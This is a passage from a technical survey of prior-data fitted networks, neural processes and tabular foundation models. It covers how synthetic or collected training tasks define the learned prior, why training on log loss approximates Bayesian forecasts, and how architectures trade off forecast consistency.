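
The last entry covers cases such as predicting for a hospital with no rows in the training data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also credits some ideas to the generator of a competing network, TabICLv2.

Several of these additions fix known failures. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapid oscillations, so the next generator produced better ones. Benchmarks then showed networks of this type falling behind on grouped data and on categories with many values, and TabPFN-3.5's generator produces more of both. The prior therefore depends partly on real data, though indirectly, because developers study benchmark results and rewrite the generator. If a builder does the same without keeping some real data sets out of the process, the final test will overstate the network's performance.

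The best evidence that the generator matters comes from an experiment that changed the generator but kept the same network. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its network did substantially worse when trained on data from the generator of its predecessor, TabICL. Differences between successive TabPFN releases are harder to interpret because the networks changed too. For instance, TabPFN-3.5 is twice as wide as TabPFN-3 and encodes table cells differently.

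A simulator's most obvious weakness is that it may leave out the kind of data the user has. Prior Labs found that heavily tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on the grouped, time-ordered and large tables of one recent benchmark. However, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the competing methods on the grouped and time-ordered tables with up to 100,000 rows.

The program may also produce the right kind of task too rarely. Müller and colleagues point out that a PFN's training effort on any explanation is proportional to its prior probability. Most priors favour simple functions, so the network trains mostly on easy data sets. Müller and colleagues suggest generating hard data sets more often and weighting the data sets to correct for the change.

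Shortcuts in the program that generates training tasks can unintentionally change the prior. The generator in *TabAbax* (2026) discards any graph whose target cannot be learned from the other columns and draws another. This saves training effort, but a Bayesian with the resulting prior would start out certain that the target in every table can be learned from the other columns. It would be worth testing such a network on tables of pure noise before using it to decide whether two variables are related at all.

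Researchers can adapt an existing generator instead of writing one from scratch. *TabOmics* (2026) presents a network for biological tables with very many measured features. It uses the public TabICLv2 generator, but deletes some values at random and widens the tables in the later stages of training. These changes require some knowledge of what such tables look like, but no theory of the biology.

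### Training on collected data

Garnelo and colleagues trained the CNP on photographs of faces without having to specify what faces look like. They also trained it on handwritten digits. Given a single black pixel at the edge of an image, which provides almost no information about the digit, the network predicted roughly the average of all the digits in the collection. That is a reasonable prediction for someone who knows little beyond the collection, and the network learned it entirely from the data.

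TabDPT likewise trains on real tables. Stith and colleagues explain that this works because the loss can be computed from the recorded outcome, without knowing the correct forecast. A single table can also supply many tasks, since the builder can sample different rows and choose different target columns.

The builder needs to know which data sets are relevant, and this can be easier than writing down how they arise. But Stith and colleagues say that collecting real tables in sufficient number and variety has proved difficult, which is why most networks of this kind train on synthetic ones.

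Training on collected data also has problems. A public archive over-represents the kinds of data people chose to upload, and so does the prior that the network learns from it. The archive may also contain data sets that are later used to test the network. Müller and colleagues note that such leakage is a serious problem for forecasting networks trained on real time series, and that training only on synthetic data avoids it.

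It is still unclear whether training on synthetic or real tables gives better forecasts. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, TabPFN-3 scored 72 Elo points above a tuned ensemble of Real-TabPFN-2.5, an earlier related model trained on real tables as well as synthetic ones. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 60 per cent of comparisons. TabPFN-3 was trained only on synthetic data, so real tables are evidently not necessary for top results. But it also had a new architecture and far more training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether synthetic tables are better than real ones.

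Ordinary data sets can't provide the training tasks for some questions, such as how a drug affects a particular patient. Records show what happened to patients who took the drug and to others who didn't, but never both outcomes for the same patient. A network that estimates such effects needs both outcomes during training, so Stith and colleagues conclude that its tasks have to come from a simulator.

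The simulator's author then has to make an assumption that nobody can test with the patient records, however many there are. Doctors may give the drug mainly to sicker patients, and the records may not show who was sicker. CausalPFN, one network of this type, was trained on a simulator in which the recorded columns always account for such differences, while Do-PFN was trained on one in which they sometimes don't. CausalPFN does better on problems where its assumption holds, partly because its simulator covers fewer possibilities.

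### Learning an explicit prior from many data sets

A builder with a collection of related data sets can also use them to fit a prior that someone can examine afterwards. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) does this for *Bayesian neural networks*, which treat the weights as uncertain and give them a prior. This prior is hard to choose by hand because a single weight has no obvious meaning. The usual convenient choices also make very large networks behave like Gaussian processes, which removes much of the reason for using a neural network.

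Their model, the Bayesian neural network process, has a Gaussian prior for the weights of each layer. The means and covariances of these priors are adjustable. For a new context set, the model works through the layers in order:

1. For each context point, a small helper network proposes what the layer's output should be and how much noise to attach to that proposal. The last layer uses the actual outcomes instead of proposals.
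2. Given these values, finding the layer's weights is a linear regression with a Gaussian prior, so the posterior has an exact formula.
3. The model draws weights from that posterior, computes the layer's outputs and passes them to the next layer.

Training adjusts the helper networks and the priors together, across all the data sets. The objective combines a term that rewards good predictions of the targets, as in any neural process, with a lower bound on the log probability of the context data under the prior. The gap between the bound and that log probability is exactly the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one, so raising the bound favors a prior that makes the data likely and an approximate posterior close to the true one. A user can sample functions from the trained prior and inspect them, which a CNP doesn't allow.

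Rochussen and Fortuin trained the model on sawtooth curves, step functions and synthetic heart traces. They found that functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. When they trained it on handwritten digits, many images drawn from the prior were recognisable. So simple Gaussian priors over weights can describe complicated functions with the right means and covariances.

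Good inference still matters when the prior is good. Rochussen and Fortuin combined priors learned in this way with several methods of approximate inference, including a form of MCMC. They tested the combinations on three kinds of synthetic curve and on a rainfall problem in which the network had to predict for Switzerland without any Swiss readings. The learned prior almost always gave better predictions than a standard one, but results still differed considerably between inference methods that used the same learned prior.

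For someone with little data, the most useful result is that the Bayesian neural network process lets its builder fix the prior for some weights at a standard setting and learn it for the rest. It can do this because it keeps the prior knowledge separate from the inference. In an ordinary neural process, the same weights store the prior knowledge and carry out the inference, so the builder can't constrain one without affecting the other.

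Rochussen and Fortuin tried this on two problems. The first was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from size and weight. They trained the model on just two data sets, one of males and one of females, and tested it on a third, of infants. Learning 80 per cent of the prior worked best, and the fully flexible models overfitted. In the second problem, they trained the model on ten groups of cells and used it to predict how specialised the cells in another group were. Learning half of the prior worked best.

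Each problem had only one test data set, so the figures of 80 and 50 per cent are rough. A user can't know the best share in advance and needs another data set to find it, which someone with only two may not be able to spare. The method takes a lot of computation for wide networks. It also can't help someone with only one data set, since there is nothing to learn the prior from.

### Building in a symmetry

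Some knowledge is so general that it's more efficient to build it into the network than to teach it by example. Suppose a CNP trains on temperature curves from hours 0 to 10, and a user then gives it readings from hours 100 to 110. The weather may behave exactly as before, but every input is now outside the training range. If the starting point of the clock doesn't matter, a designer can build the network so that adding 100 hours to every input shifts the forecast by 100 hours and leaves it otherwise unchanged, a property called *translation equivariance*.

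A network whose forecasts shift along with the data matches a property of the prior called *stationarity*, which means that a random function's statistical behaviour is the same everywhere. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues explain in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* that the correct Bayesian forecasts for a stationary function also shift along with the data. A network whose forecasts don't shift this way can't match the correct ones everywhere.

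The convolutional conditional neural process (ConvCNP) has the property by design. Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues introduced it in the 2019 paper *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, whose title Bruinsma's 2024 work shares. A CNP summarises the context as a list of numbers, and there is no natural way to shift such a list by 100 hours. The ConvCNP summarises it as curves instead:

1. Place a smooth bump at the position of every context point. One curve adds up bumps of equal height and records where the data lie. A second curve scales each bump by the observed value.
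2. Read off both curves at evenly spaced positions and pass them through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position.
3. Smooth the result back into continuous curves that give a mean and variance at any target.

The first curve lets the network distinguish a reading of zero from no reading at all. Gordon and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, this general form can represent every continuous rule that ignores the order of the data and whose predictions shift along with the data, so building in the symmetry doesn't exclude any such rule. In practice the shift symmetry holds only approximately because of the evenly spaced grid, and the approximation is worse for patterns finer than the grid's spacing.

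Foong and colleagues tested this on curves drawn from a Gaussian process. They compared convolutional models with an attentive neural process, which extends the plain CNP by letting each target give more weight to some context points than to others. Within the training range, the ConvCNP had an average log loss of 0.88, close to the 0.84 of exact forecasts that also treat each target separately. Its loss beyond the range was 0.87, while the attentive process's loss rose from 0.73 within the range to 1.39 beyond it. The attentive process could beat 0.84 because it forecasts targets jointly, so it is fairer to compare it with a convolutional model that does the same. That model's loss was 0.58 both inside and outside the range. The losses reported for both joint models are upper limits, so 1.39 may overstate the attentive process's true loss, but plots also showed its forecasts failing badly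 outside the training range.

*Practical Equivariances via Relational Conditional Neural Processes* (2023) tested the effect of assuming the wrong symmetry, using small centred images in which position matters because the digit or face is always in the middle. It compared a plain CNP with a relational one, which uses only the differences between positions. The plain CNP was better with two known pixels, but the relational one overtook it with more, so the false assumption did most harm when data were scarce. The ConvCNP beat both, although it makes the same assumption. One possible reason is that convolutional networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, which reveals some information about absolute position.

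A designer needs to be confident that a symmetry holds before building it in, because more training data will not remove it. Rainfall may follow the same rules across a plain but different rules on the two sides of a mountain range, unless altitude is one of the inputs.

### Will Bayesian prediction move to prior-fitting?

Müller and colleagues predict that PFNs "will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction". They argue mainly that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while the supply of real data in many fields hardly grows. A PFN can use that computing power to improve its predictions by training on more synthetic data, which helps most where real data are scarce.

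They also argue that PFNs make modelling easier. To handle missing values, the builder of a PFN can delete some values from the training tables, while a conventional modeller has to work out how missing values affect the inference. Trained PFNs are fast too, and Müller and colleagues cite speed-ups of more than 200 times over earlier methods on small problems and more than 10,000 times for predicting learning curves.

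Those figures exclude training, which took 2,700 GPU hours for TabPFN v2, or about two weeks on eight GPUs. If a conventional analysis needed one hour on a single GPU of the same kind, the network would have to replace roughly 2,700 analyses to make up for its training time. That is few for a public network with thousands of users, but many for a laboratory with its own prior and a handful of experiments.

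Some objections to PFNs have weakened since 2025. Critics said that they could not handle large data sets, and Müller and colleagues conceded that conventional methods usually performed better on such data. The limit has since risen from about 10,000 rows to a million, but computation still grows with the square of the number of rows on large tables.

A PFN's prior is also hard to inspect, because nobody can tell from the program that generates the training data how probable it makes a given data set. Müller and colleagues reply that the assumptions are explicit in the program itself, which is a kind of transparency. That is true only if people can see the program. *TabICLv2* could not include TabPFN v2's generator in its comparison because the generator isn't public. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) leaves several networks out of its analysis because their training sources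 cannot be reconstructed well enough. It also had to assume the numerical settings for another network, Mitra, because the published description lacked them.

The objection is much weaker when the generator is public. Someone who wants to know how strongly the prior favours smooth relationships can generate ten thousand tables and count how many contain them. This examines the intended prior, though, and an imperfectly trained network may behave differently. Examining the network's internals gives another partial answer. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) describes a decoder that recovers information about causes and effects from TabPFN v2's middle layers. That information could help explain a single forecast, but it is far from a description of the prior.

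The other lasting objection is that changing the prior requires retraining. An expert who thinks a model assumes too little noise can edit one line of an MCMC analysis and rerun it, but with a PFN they would have to change the generator and train the network again.

Müller and colleagues propose supplying the prior at prediction time. Researchers have already trained PFNs that accept extra inputs, such as a user's belief about where the best setting of a machine lies. A more ambitious version would accept a short program that describes the prior. The user might specify that the weights of a linear model come from a standard Gaussian and that the outcomes have a certain amount of noise, and the network would predict as a Bayesian with that prior would. To train it, the builder would generate many random programs and sample data sets from each.

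This idea is promising, but so far it is only a proposal. Somebody still has to choose the distribution of training programs, and the network may do badly on a program unlike those it was trained on. Users would also need a way to check that the network had followed the program they wrote.

A network trained on a correct simulator can still make incorrect forecasts. Müller and colleagues trained the original PFN architecture on simulated coins and then gave it contexts containing only heads. Under a uniform prior, the probability of another head should be 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten. The network could not produce these answers because its architecture has difficulty counting identical examples. TabPFN v2 works around this by adding random noise as an extra input.

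### A guide to choosing

The choice depends mainly on how many related data sets the builder has and how much they trust their own knowledge of the field. The boundaries between the rows are approximate.

| Related data sets | Reliable domain knowledge | Weak domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Write a simulator and train a PFN if there will be many analyses. For a few, use MCMC with an explicit prior. | Use an existing tabular foundation model, and compare it with a tuned conventional model on held-out rows. |
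| Two to a few dozen | Write a simulator, and use the real data sets to check and correct it. | Learn part of an explicit prior and keep the rest at a standard setting. |
| Hundreds or more | Train on the real data sets, and add simulated ones for important cases that are rare in the collection. | Train a neural process on the real data sets. |

If the builder is sure of a symmetry, it is worth adding to any newly trained network in the table. This matters most when there are few data sets, because a network may learn the symmetry from a large collection anyway, at least within the range the collection covers. Answering questions about the effect of an intervention requires a simulator or an explicit causal model, no matter how many ordinary data sets there are.

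Builders choosing between several sources of tasks can compare them with little compute. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a procedure that trains identical small networks, one per source, on the same number of tasks each, then compares their performance on real tables. One of the sources it tests is itself a collection of real data, so builders can also use the procedure to compare a simulator with data sets they already have.

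## What training on prediction error achieves

Training only adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss on the tasks its builder chose. The forecasts with the lowest possible average loss are the posterior predictive distributions under the training prior, even though no step of training computes a posterior.

### Why the lowest loss belongs to the Bayesian

Suppose a program draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses a coin that lands heads with probability r eleven times, shows the network the first ten tosses, and scores its forecast for the eleventh. Every number of heads from zero to ten is equally likely in the first ten tosses, so about 91,000 of a million tasks start with seven heads in ten. In some of those tasks r is near 0.7, while in others it is near 0.5 and the coin happened to land heads more often than usual. Across all of them, the eleventh toss lands heads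 two thirds of the time, which matches the 8/12 given by Laplace's rule of succession.

The network can't distinguish these tasks, so its average log loss is lowest, at 0.6365, when it forecasts 2/3 in all of them. If it forecasts the raw frequency, 0.7, its average loss is 0.6391. The difference of 0.0026 is the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the network's.

The same reasoning works for any prior. Write p(y | x, D) for the posterior predictive distribution given context set D and target input x, and q(y | x, D) for the network's output. Among all the training tasks that produce this D and x, the outcomes y follow p. The average loss on those tasks is therefore

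E[−log q(y | x, D)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the *entropy* of p, the average log loss that p itself would have. Averaging over all the context sets and targets that training produces gives

expected log loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The network cannot change the entropy term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. So the ideal minimiser is the posterior predictive distribution, as Müller and colleagues showed for PFNs in 2021.

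The program draws r first and then the tosses, so by Bayes' rule, the values of r among coins that produce a particular sequence of tosses follow the posterior distribution. Training doesn't require evaluating the prior density, and the network is never given r.

The entropy is usually unknown, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell how close a network is to the Bayesian forecast. But the entropy is the same for every method tested on the same tasks, so the difference in loss between two methods is the difference in their average KL divergence from that forecast. Müller and colleagues used this to compare methods on Gaussian processes with unknown kernel settings, where nobody can compute the Bayesian forecast exactly. Their PFN had a lower loss than both MCMC and the common shortcut of picking the single most plausible settings, so it was closer to the Bayesian forecast.

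### What the derivation assumes

The derivation describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. To reach it, the network must have enough capacity for some setting of its weights to produce the correct forecasts. A plain CNP fails this condition for coins, because it can't distinguish seven heads in ten from seventy in a hundred. Training must also use enough tasks for their average loss to be close to the average over the whole prior, and the optimiser must find weights close to the best ones. The training contexts must also cover the sizes that users will supply. If they all contain ten tosses, the training loss doesn't measure how well the network forecasts from a hundred.

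Even a well-trained network can be inaccurate on rare context sets, because the average loss weights each context set by how often training produces it. Under the prior worth fifty heads and fifty tails, only about one coin in 680 lands heads ten times in a row, after which the correct forecast is 60/110, about 0.545. Forecasting 0.75 instead would increase a network's average loss by only 0.00014, which would be easy to miss.

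The network's predictions for contexts that never occur in training don't affect the loss. If every training coin has either two heads or two tails, for example, no context contains both outcomes, so the loss doesn't depend on what the network would predict after seeing a head and a tail.

Another complication is that the KL divergence can fail as a training loss when the unknown is a whole function. In *The Gaussian Neural Process*, Bruinsma, Requeima and colleagues (2020) give the example of two Gaussian processes with the same smooth kernel, except that one has a slightly larger variance. The KL divergence between them is infinite however small the difference, so an optimiser could not use it to find the right variance. They prove that, under some conditions, the problem disappears if the observations are noisy and the loss averages over finite sets of targets, as it already does when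 people train neural processes.

### What a Gaussian output can match

Many neural processes can only output a Gaussian for each target. Suppose the posterior predictive distribution at some target has mean μ and variance v, and the network outputs a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². Its expected log loss there is

½ log(2πs²) + (v + (μ − m)²) / (2s²)

For any s², the loss is lowest at m = μ. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero then gives s² = v. If the network treats targets as independent, their losses add, so the same holds at every target. The best such network therefore matches only the posterior's mean and variance at each point. Bruinsma and colleagues proved the corresponding result for networks that output a joint Gaussian, which can also match the covariances between targets.

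A forecast can match the mean and variance and still be poor. Suppose a room has an equal chance of being near 20 degrees tomorrow, if the heating works, or near 10, if it fails. The temperature will typically be within about one degree of 20 or 10. The best Gaussian forecast has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, so it gives a 16 per cent probability to temperatures between 14 and 16, which almost never occur.

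Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) divide the range of outcomes into bins and give each bin a probability. Müller and colleagues set the bin edges so that every bin is equally likely under the prior. They proved that, with enough bins, such a forecast can approximate almost any density on a bounded range as closely as desired.

### How close trained networks come

The clearest tests use tasks with a known correct forecast. In 2021, Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel. Its means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones in plots. Its log loss was very close to that of the exact forecast on data sets of up to 2,000 examples, and the gap shrank as they trained on more data sets.

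That success did not automatically extend to problems with many inputs. Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025), in *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, changed the network's *attention*, the transformer operation that sets how much weight each context point gets. Standard PFNs compute these weights from inputs and outcomes together. In a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the weights in the mean forecast depend on the inputs alone, so their version computes attention weights from the inputs and uses the outcomes only as the values it combines. The table gives the mean squared errors of their transformers, in millionths.

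| Number of inputs | Exact Gaussian process | PFN, standard attention | PFN, decoupled-value attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 128 | 123 |
| 2 | 129 | 178 | 197 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 243 | 28 |
| 10 | 347 | 3,560 | 498 |

Decoupled-value attention made little difference with one or two inputs. The standard network's loss stopped improving almost as soon as training began when there were ten inputs. The objective was the same, so the failure came from the network and its optimisation. Decoupled-value attention reduced the final log loss from −0.81 to −1.37 (log loss can be negative when forecasts are densities). By the decomposition above, the average KL divergence from the correct forecast therefore fell by about 0.56. With five inputs, the new network's squared error was still eight times that of the exact method.

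*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested small transformers, most with under three million weights, on other problems with known answers. In one problem, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After seeing some of the pairs, a Bayesian gives equal probability to every partner not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, too many for the network to have memorised. For symbols it hadn't yet seen, the network's forecasts had an average KL divergence of 0.0008 from the correct ones.

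In another problem, a system moves at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives the probabilities that govern the system and must track which state the system is probably in. Agarwal and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.00011 and a total variation distance of 0.018. These figures can't both describe the same forecasts, because a KL divergence that small would keep the average distance below 0.0075. The match may therefore be less precise than the KL divergence suggests.

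They also tried linear regression with three unknown weights and six context points. The transformer's KL divergence was 0.034, about forty times as large as in the pairing problem. A conventional network without attention, given the same number of weights and the whole context, had a divergence of 0.22. It also did far worse on the pairing problem, where the average error in its entropy was 1.85 bits, against less than 0.01 for the transformer. Both networks were trained to minimise the same loss, but only the transformer got close to the ideal minimiser.

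### A transformer that can carry out the calculation

In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) proved that suitable weights exist for Gaussian process regression by constructing a transformer that computes the forecast step by step.

Computing the exact mean and variance requires solving a system of linear equations for each, usually by inverting a matrix. The constructed transformer instead uses an older method called Richardson iteration, which starts with a guess of zero, measures how far the guess is from the data, and partly corrects it. Each attention layer performs one correction for the mean and variance together. A small network at the end converts the mean and variance into probabilities for the bins.

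For a single reading of 2 with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, the exact mean at that input is 1.6. With a step size of 0.5, the estimates after successive layers are 1, 1.375, 1.516 and 1.568. Each layer reduces the error to 37.5 per cent of its previous value.

The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the network's forecast and the exact one, up to a constant factor, by the sum of four terms:

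e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

L is the number of attention layers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context set and the step size. δ is the error of the small final network, C is the number of bins, and ε is the probability that the outcome falls outside the range of the bins. More layers reduce the first term exponentially, and more bins reduce the third.

The proof assumes that the kernel and the noise variance are fixed and that attention can compute the kernel exactly. The step size must also be small enough for the context. Suppose the context contains ten readings of 2 at the same input instead of one. The exact mean is now 1.95, but with the same step size of 0.5 the first two layers give 10 and −31, and later values grow in magnitude. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as standard transformers do, fixes this: the first two layers give 1 and 1.49, and later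 ones approach 1.95.

Kang and colleagues saw the same effect in trained networks. They trained on contexts of 64 to 128 points and tested on contexts of 40 to 200. Error rose sharply outside the training range without normalised weights but stayed stable with them. Even with normalisation, the number of layers that guarantees a given accuracy for a common smooth kernel grows in proportion to the number of context points. This number is sufficient for their particular construction, but trained networks may need fewer.

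The theorem shows that a transformer can represent these forecasts, but Kang and colleagues state that it does not show that ordinary training finds the weights to do so. Their trained networks kept much of the construction's structure, so the experiments are only partial evidence about PFNs in general.

Researchers have also studied the internal activity of ordinary trained PFNs. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them wave-shaped data and found that they could read the wave's frequency from this activity with a simple linear formula. A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel would need this information, because the kernel is determined by how much weight it gives each frequency. In four of the networks, they also replaced some of this activity with activity from another data set. The forecasts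 shifted towards those for the other data, far more than when they replaced an equal amount of activity chosen at random. So the networks use the information, though perhaps not in the way that Kang and colleagues' construction does.

### Which prior a few tasks teach

The derivation so far assumes that every training task is new. A builder with collected data may have only a limited number of distinct tasks. The training prior is then the distribution over those tasks, so the ideal minimiser predicts as though no others exist.

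Suppose all the training coins have an r of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, in equal numbers. After seven heads in ten tosses, the ideal forecast is 0.688, close to the 0.667 given by Laplace's rule. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 0.700, but the ideal forecast is 0.800, because no training coin has an r of 0.7 and 0.8 fits the tosses far better than 0.5 does.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers behave this way. They drew a fixed collection of M linear regression tasks, each with eight unknown weights sampled from a standard Gaussian, and generated fresh noisy examples from these tasks throughout training. The networks predicted a single number and were trained on squared error, so the ideal prediction was the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

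Two Bayesian predictors served as references. The first has a prior that contains only the M training tasks. It averages their weight vectors, weighting each vector w in proportion to exp(−S(w)/2σ²), where S(w) is the sum of its squared errors on the context and σ² is the noise variance. The second has the full Gaussian prior. Its estimate is the *ridge regression* solution, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the context inputs and y holds the outcomes.

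With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first predictor, doing very well on new data from those tasks and poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and did so at a much smaller number of tasks than the first predictor.

Raventós and colleagues then trained networks for longer on the same tasks, which should bring them closer to the ideal minimiser. This happened with up to about 16,000 tasks. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, longer training instead brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where ridge regression has a higher loss than the ideal minimiser. With 32,768 tasks, the network was trained on each task nearly 4,000 times in the standard run and still did not specialise in them.

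The threshold roughly doubled when the number of unknown weights doubled. Penalising large network weights lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat, and enlarging a small network raised it. Raventós and colleagues also replaced each training task in the first predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor on new tasks, so blurring the training tasks together does not alone explain the result.

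They called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian forecast for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior that covers every task the collection could have contained. That prior is better for someone using the network on a new task. It also helps explain how a CNP trained on a collection of photographs can complete a face it has never seen.

### Why the switch happens

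*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one experiment, which is close to the coin example, each task is an urn containing eight kinds of ball in unknown proportions. After n draws, a general rule like Laplace's predicts a kind with probability (count + 1)/(n + 8), using that kind's count so far. A memorising rule stores the proportions of every training urn and calculates which urn is likely to be in use. The memorising rule has the lower training loss, but it gets longer with every urn added.

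They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two rules. The weights depend on the log odds in favour of memorising:

log odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising rule's training loss is. C is a penalty for that rule's extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each rule needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network follows the general rule. If training goes on long enough, the advantage can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. The switch comes later when there are more tasks, because they increase the penalty and shrink ΔL. ΔL shrinks because a large collection of urns resembles the full range of urns.

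Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three constants, γ, α and one inside C, on part of their experiments. The model then predicted the networks' outputs well, including under conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression it explained about 97 per cent of the variation. This good fit doesn't establish that the compressed length of a program determines how hard a rule is for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

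Studies disagree about what happens with many tasks. In the urn experiment, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks, which suggests that the threshold partly reflects when training stopped. But Raventós and colleagues had trained small networks for four times as long and found the threshold unchanged. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers evidence for a limit that longer training would not remove. It found that the time a network took to memorise grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks. By that formula, memorising 6,300 tasks takes 25 times as long as memorising 3,500, and a network would never memorise more than about 7,000. No finite experiment can distinguish "never" from "extremely slowly", but the difference hardly matters to a builder whose training ends long before the network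 could memorise that many tasks.

Simplified, mathematically solvable models show a similar change. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that a sharp transition remains when the training tasks share some structure, and that its position does not depend on the choice of test tasks.

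The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and measured diversity by something other than the number of tasks. As this diversity increased, the transformers went from working only on tasks like those in training to working across the whole space of tasks. A network may therefore learn less from thousands of very similar data sets than from the same number of varied ones.

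A PFN avoids memorising tasks if its simulator draws a new task for every data set. Builders who reuse a fixed collection of tasks should hold out whole tasks for testing, because new data from the training tasks can't reveal memorising. They should also stop training when the loss on the held-out tasks begins to rise. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments below the threshold, predictions on new tasks first moved closer to those of ridge regression and then further away.

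## Choosing an architecture and the conditions it guarantees

Training pushes a network's forecasts towards those of a Bayesian, but the remaining errors can make the forecasts contradict one another. A designer can rule out some contradictions by choosing an architecture whose forecasts satisfy a condition whatever its weights are. The table compares eight designs. Most entries follow comparisons in *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues, 2023) and *Flow Matching Neural Processes*.

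"Yes" means the architecture guarantees the condition. A trained network may approximately satisfy a condition that its architecture doesn't guarantee. "Order only" means the order of the targets can't affect the forecast, but adding or removing a target can.

| Design | How it forecasts several targets | Target consistency | Context consistency | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | Separately, usually with a Gaussian for each | Yes | No | Dependence between targets |
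| PFN | Separately, with a probability for each bin | Yes | No | Dependence between targets |
| Latent-variable neural process | Separately, after drawing a random code that all targets share | Yes | No | An exact training loss |
| Gaussian neural process | With one joint Gaussian | Yes | No | Forecasts of any other shape |
| Autoregressive CNP | One at a time, feeding each sampled outcome back in | No | Only in the order used | Speed with many targets |
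| Neural diffusion process | All together, by gradually removing noise | Order only | Yes, for ratios of densities | Direct sampling from a context |
| Flow-matching neural process | All together, by moving noise towards plausible outcomes | Order only | No | Speed with few targets |
| BRUNO | With an exact formula applied to transformed outcomes | Yes | Yes | Most choices of prior |

### Separate forecasts

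A CNP gets its joint forecast by multiplying the forecasts for the individual targets:

p(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₘ, D) = p(y₁ | x₁, D) × … × p(yₘ | xₘ, D)

This guarantees target consistency, because reordering the factors doesn't change their product and averaging over an unwanted target replaces its factor with 1. A standard PFN has the same property, because its forecast for each target uses the context set but not the other targets.

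The same product violates context consistency, because conditioning it on y₁ leaves the forecast for y₂ unchanged, while adding (x₁, y₁) to the context usually changes that forecast.

Treating targets as independent makes no difference when there is only one, but it can cause large errors when there are several. Suppose a room will be near 20 degrees tomorrow if the heating works and near 10 if it fails, with equal probability, and it has two thermometers, each with an error of about one degree. A PFN can correctly give each thermometer an even chance of reading about 20 or about 10. But multiplying the two forecasts gives a 50 per cent chance that the thermometers disagree by about ten degrees. With a hundred thermometers, the product makes it almost certain that their average will be within two degrees of 15, when it will really be near 10 or near 20.

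### Shared codes and joint Gaussians

The latent-variable neural process, which Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues introduced alongside the CNP, adds a random code z that all the targets share. In the example, z could record whether the heating works. The network computes a distribution for z from the context, and its joint forecast is

∫ p(z | D) p(y₁ | x₁, z) … p(yₘ | xₘ, z) dz

Target consistency still holds because integrating out an unwanted target removes its factor from the product inside the integral. Context consistency would require the distribution of z to change by Bayes' rule whenever the context grows. The encoder instead computes a new distribution from the larger context, which is not guaranteed to match the Bayesian update.

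The integral usually has no exact solution, so the builder has to train on an approximation of the log loss. Which approximation works best depends on the problem. Bruinsma and colleagues trained convolutional versions using either a lower bound on the log probability or a direct estimate of it from samples. On curves from a Gaussian process, the bound gave forecasts much closer to the exact ones, with a KL divergence of 0.06 per target against 0.25 for the direct estimate. The direct estimate did better at forecasting real numbers of hares and lynxes, with a log loss of 4.45 against 5.47 for the bound.

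A Gaussian neural process outputs a mean for every target and a covariance for every pair of targets, which avoids the integral and lets the builder compute the training loss exactly. Dropping a target removes only its mean and covariances, so target consistency holds. The most flexible convolutional version is practical only when inputs are one-dimensional, such as times.

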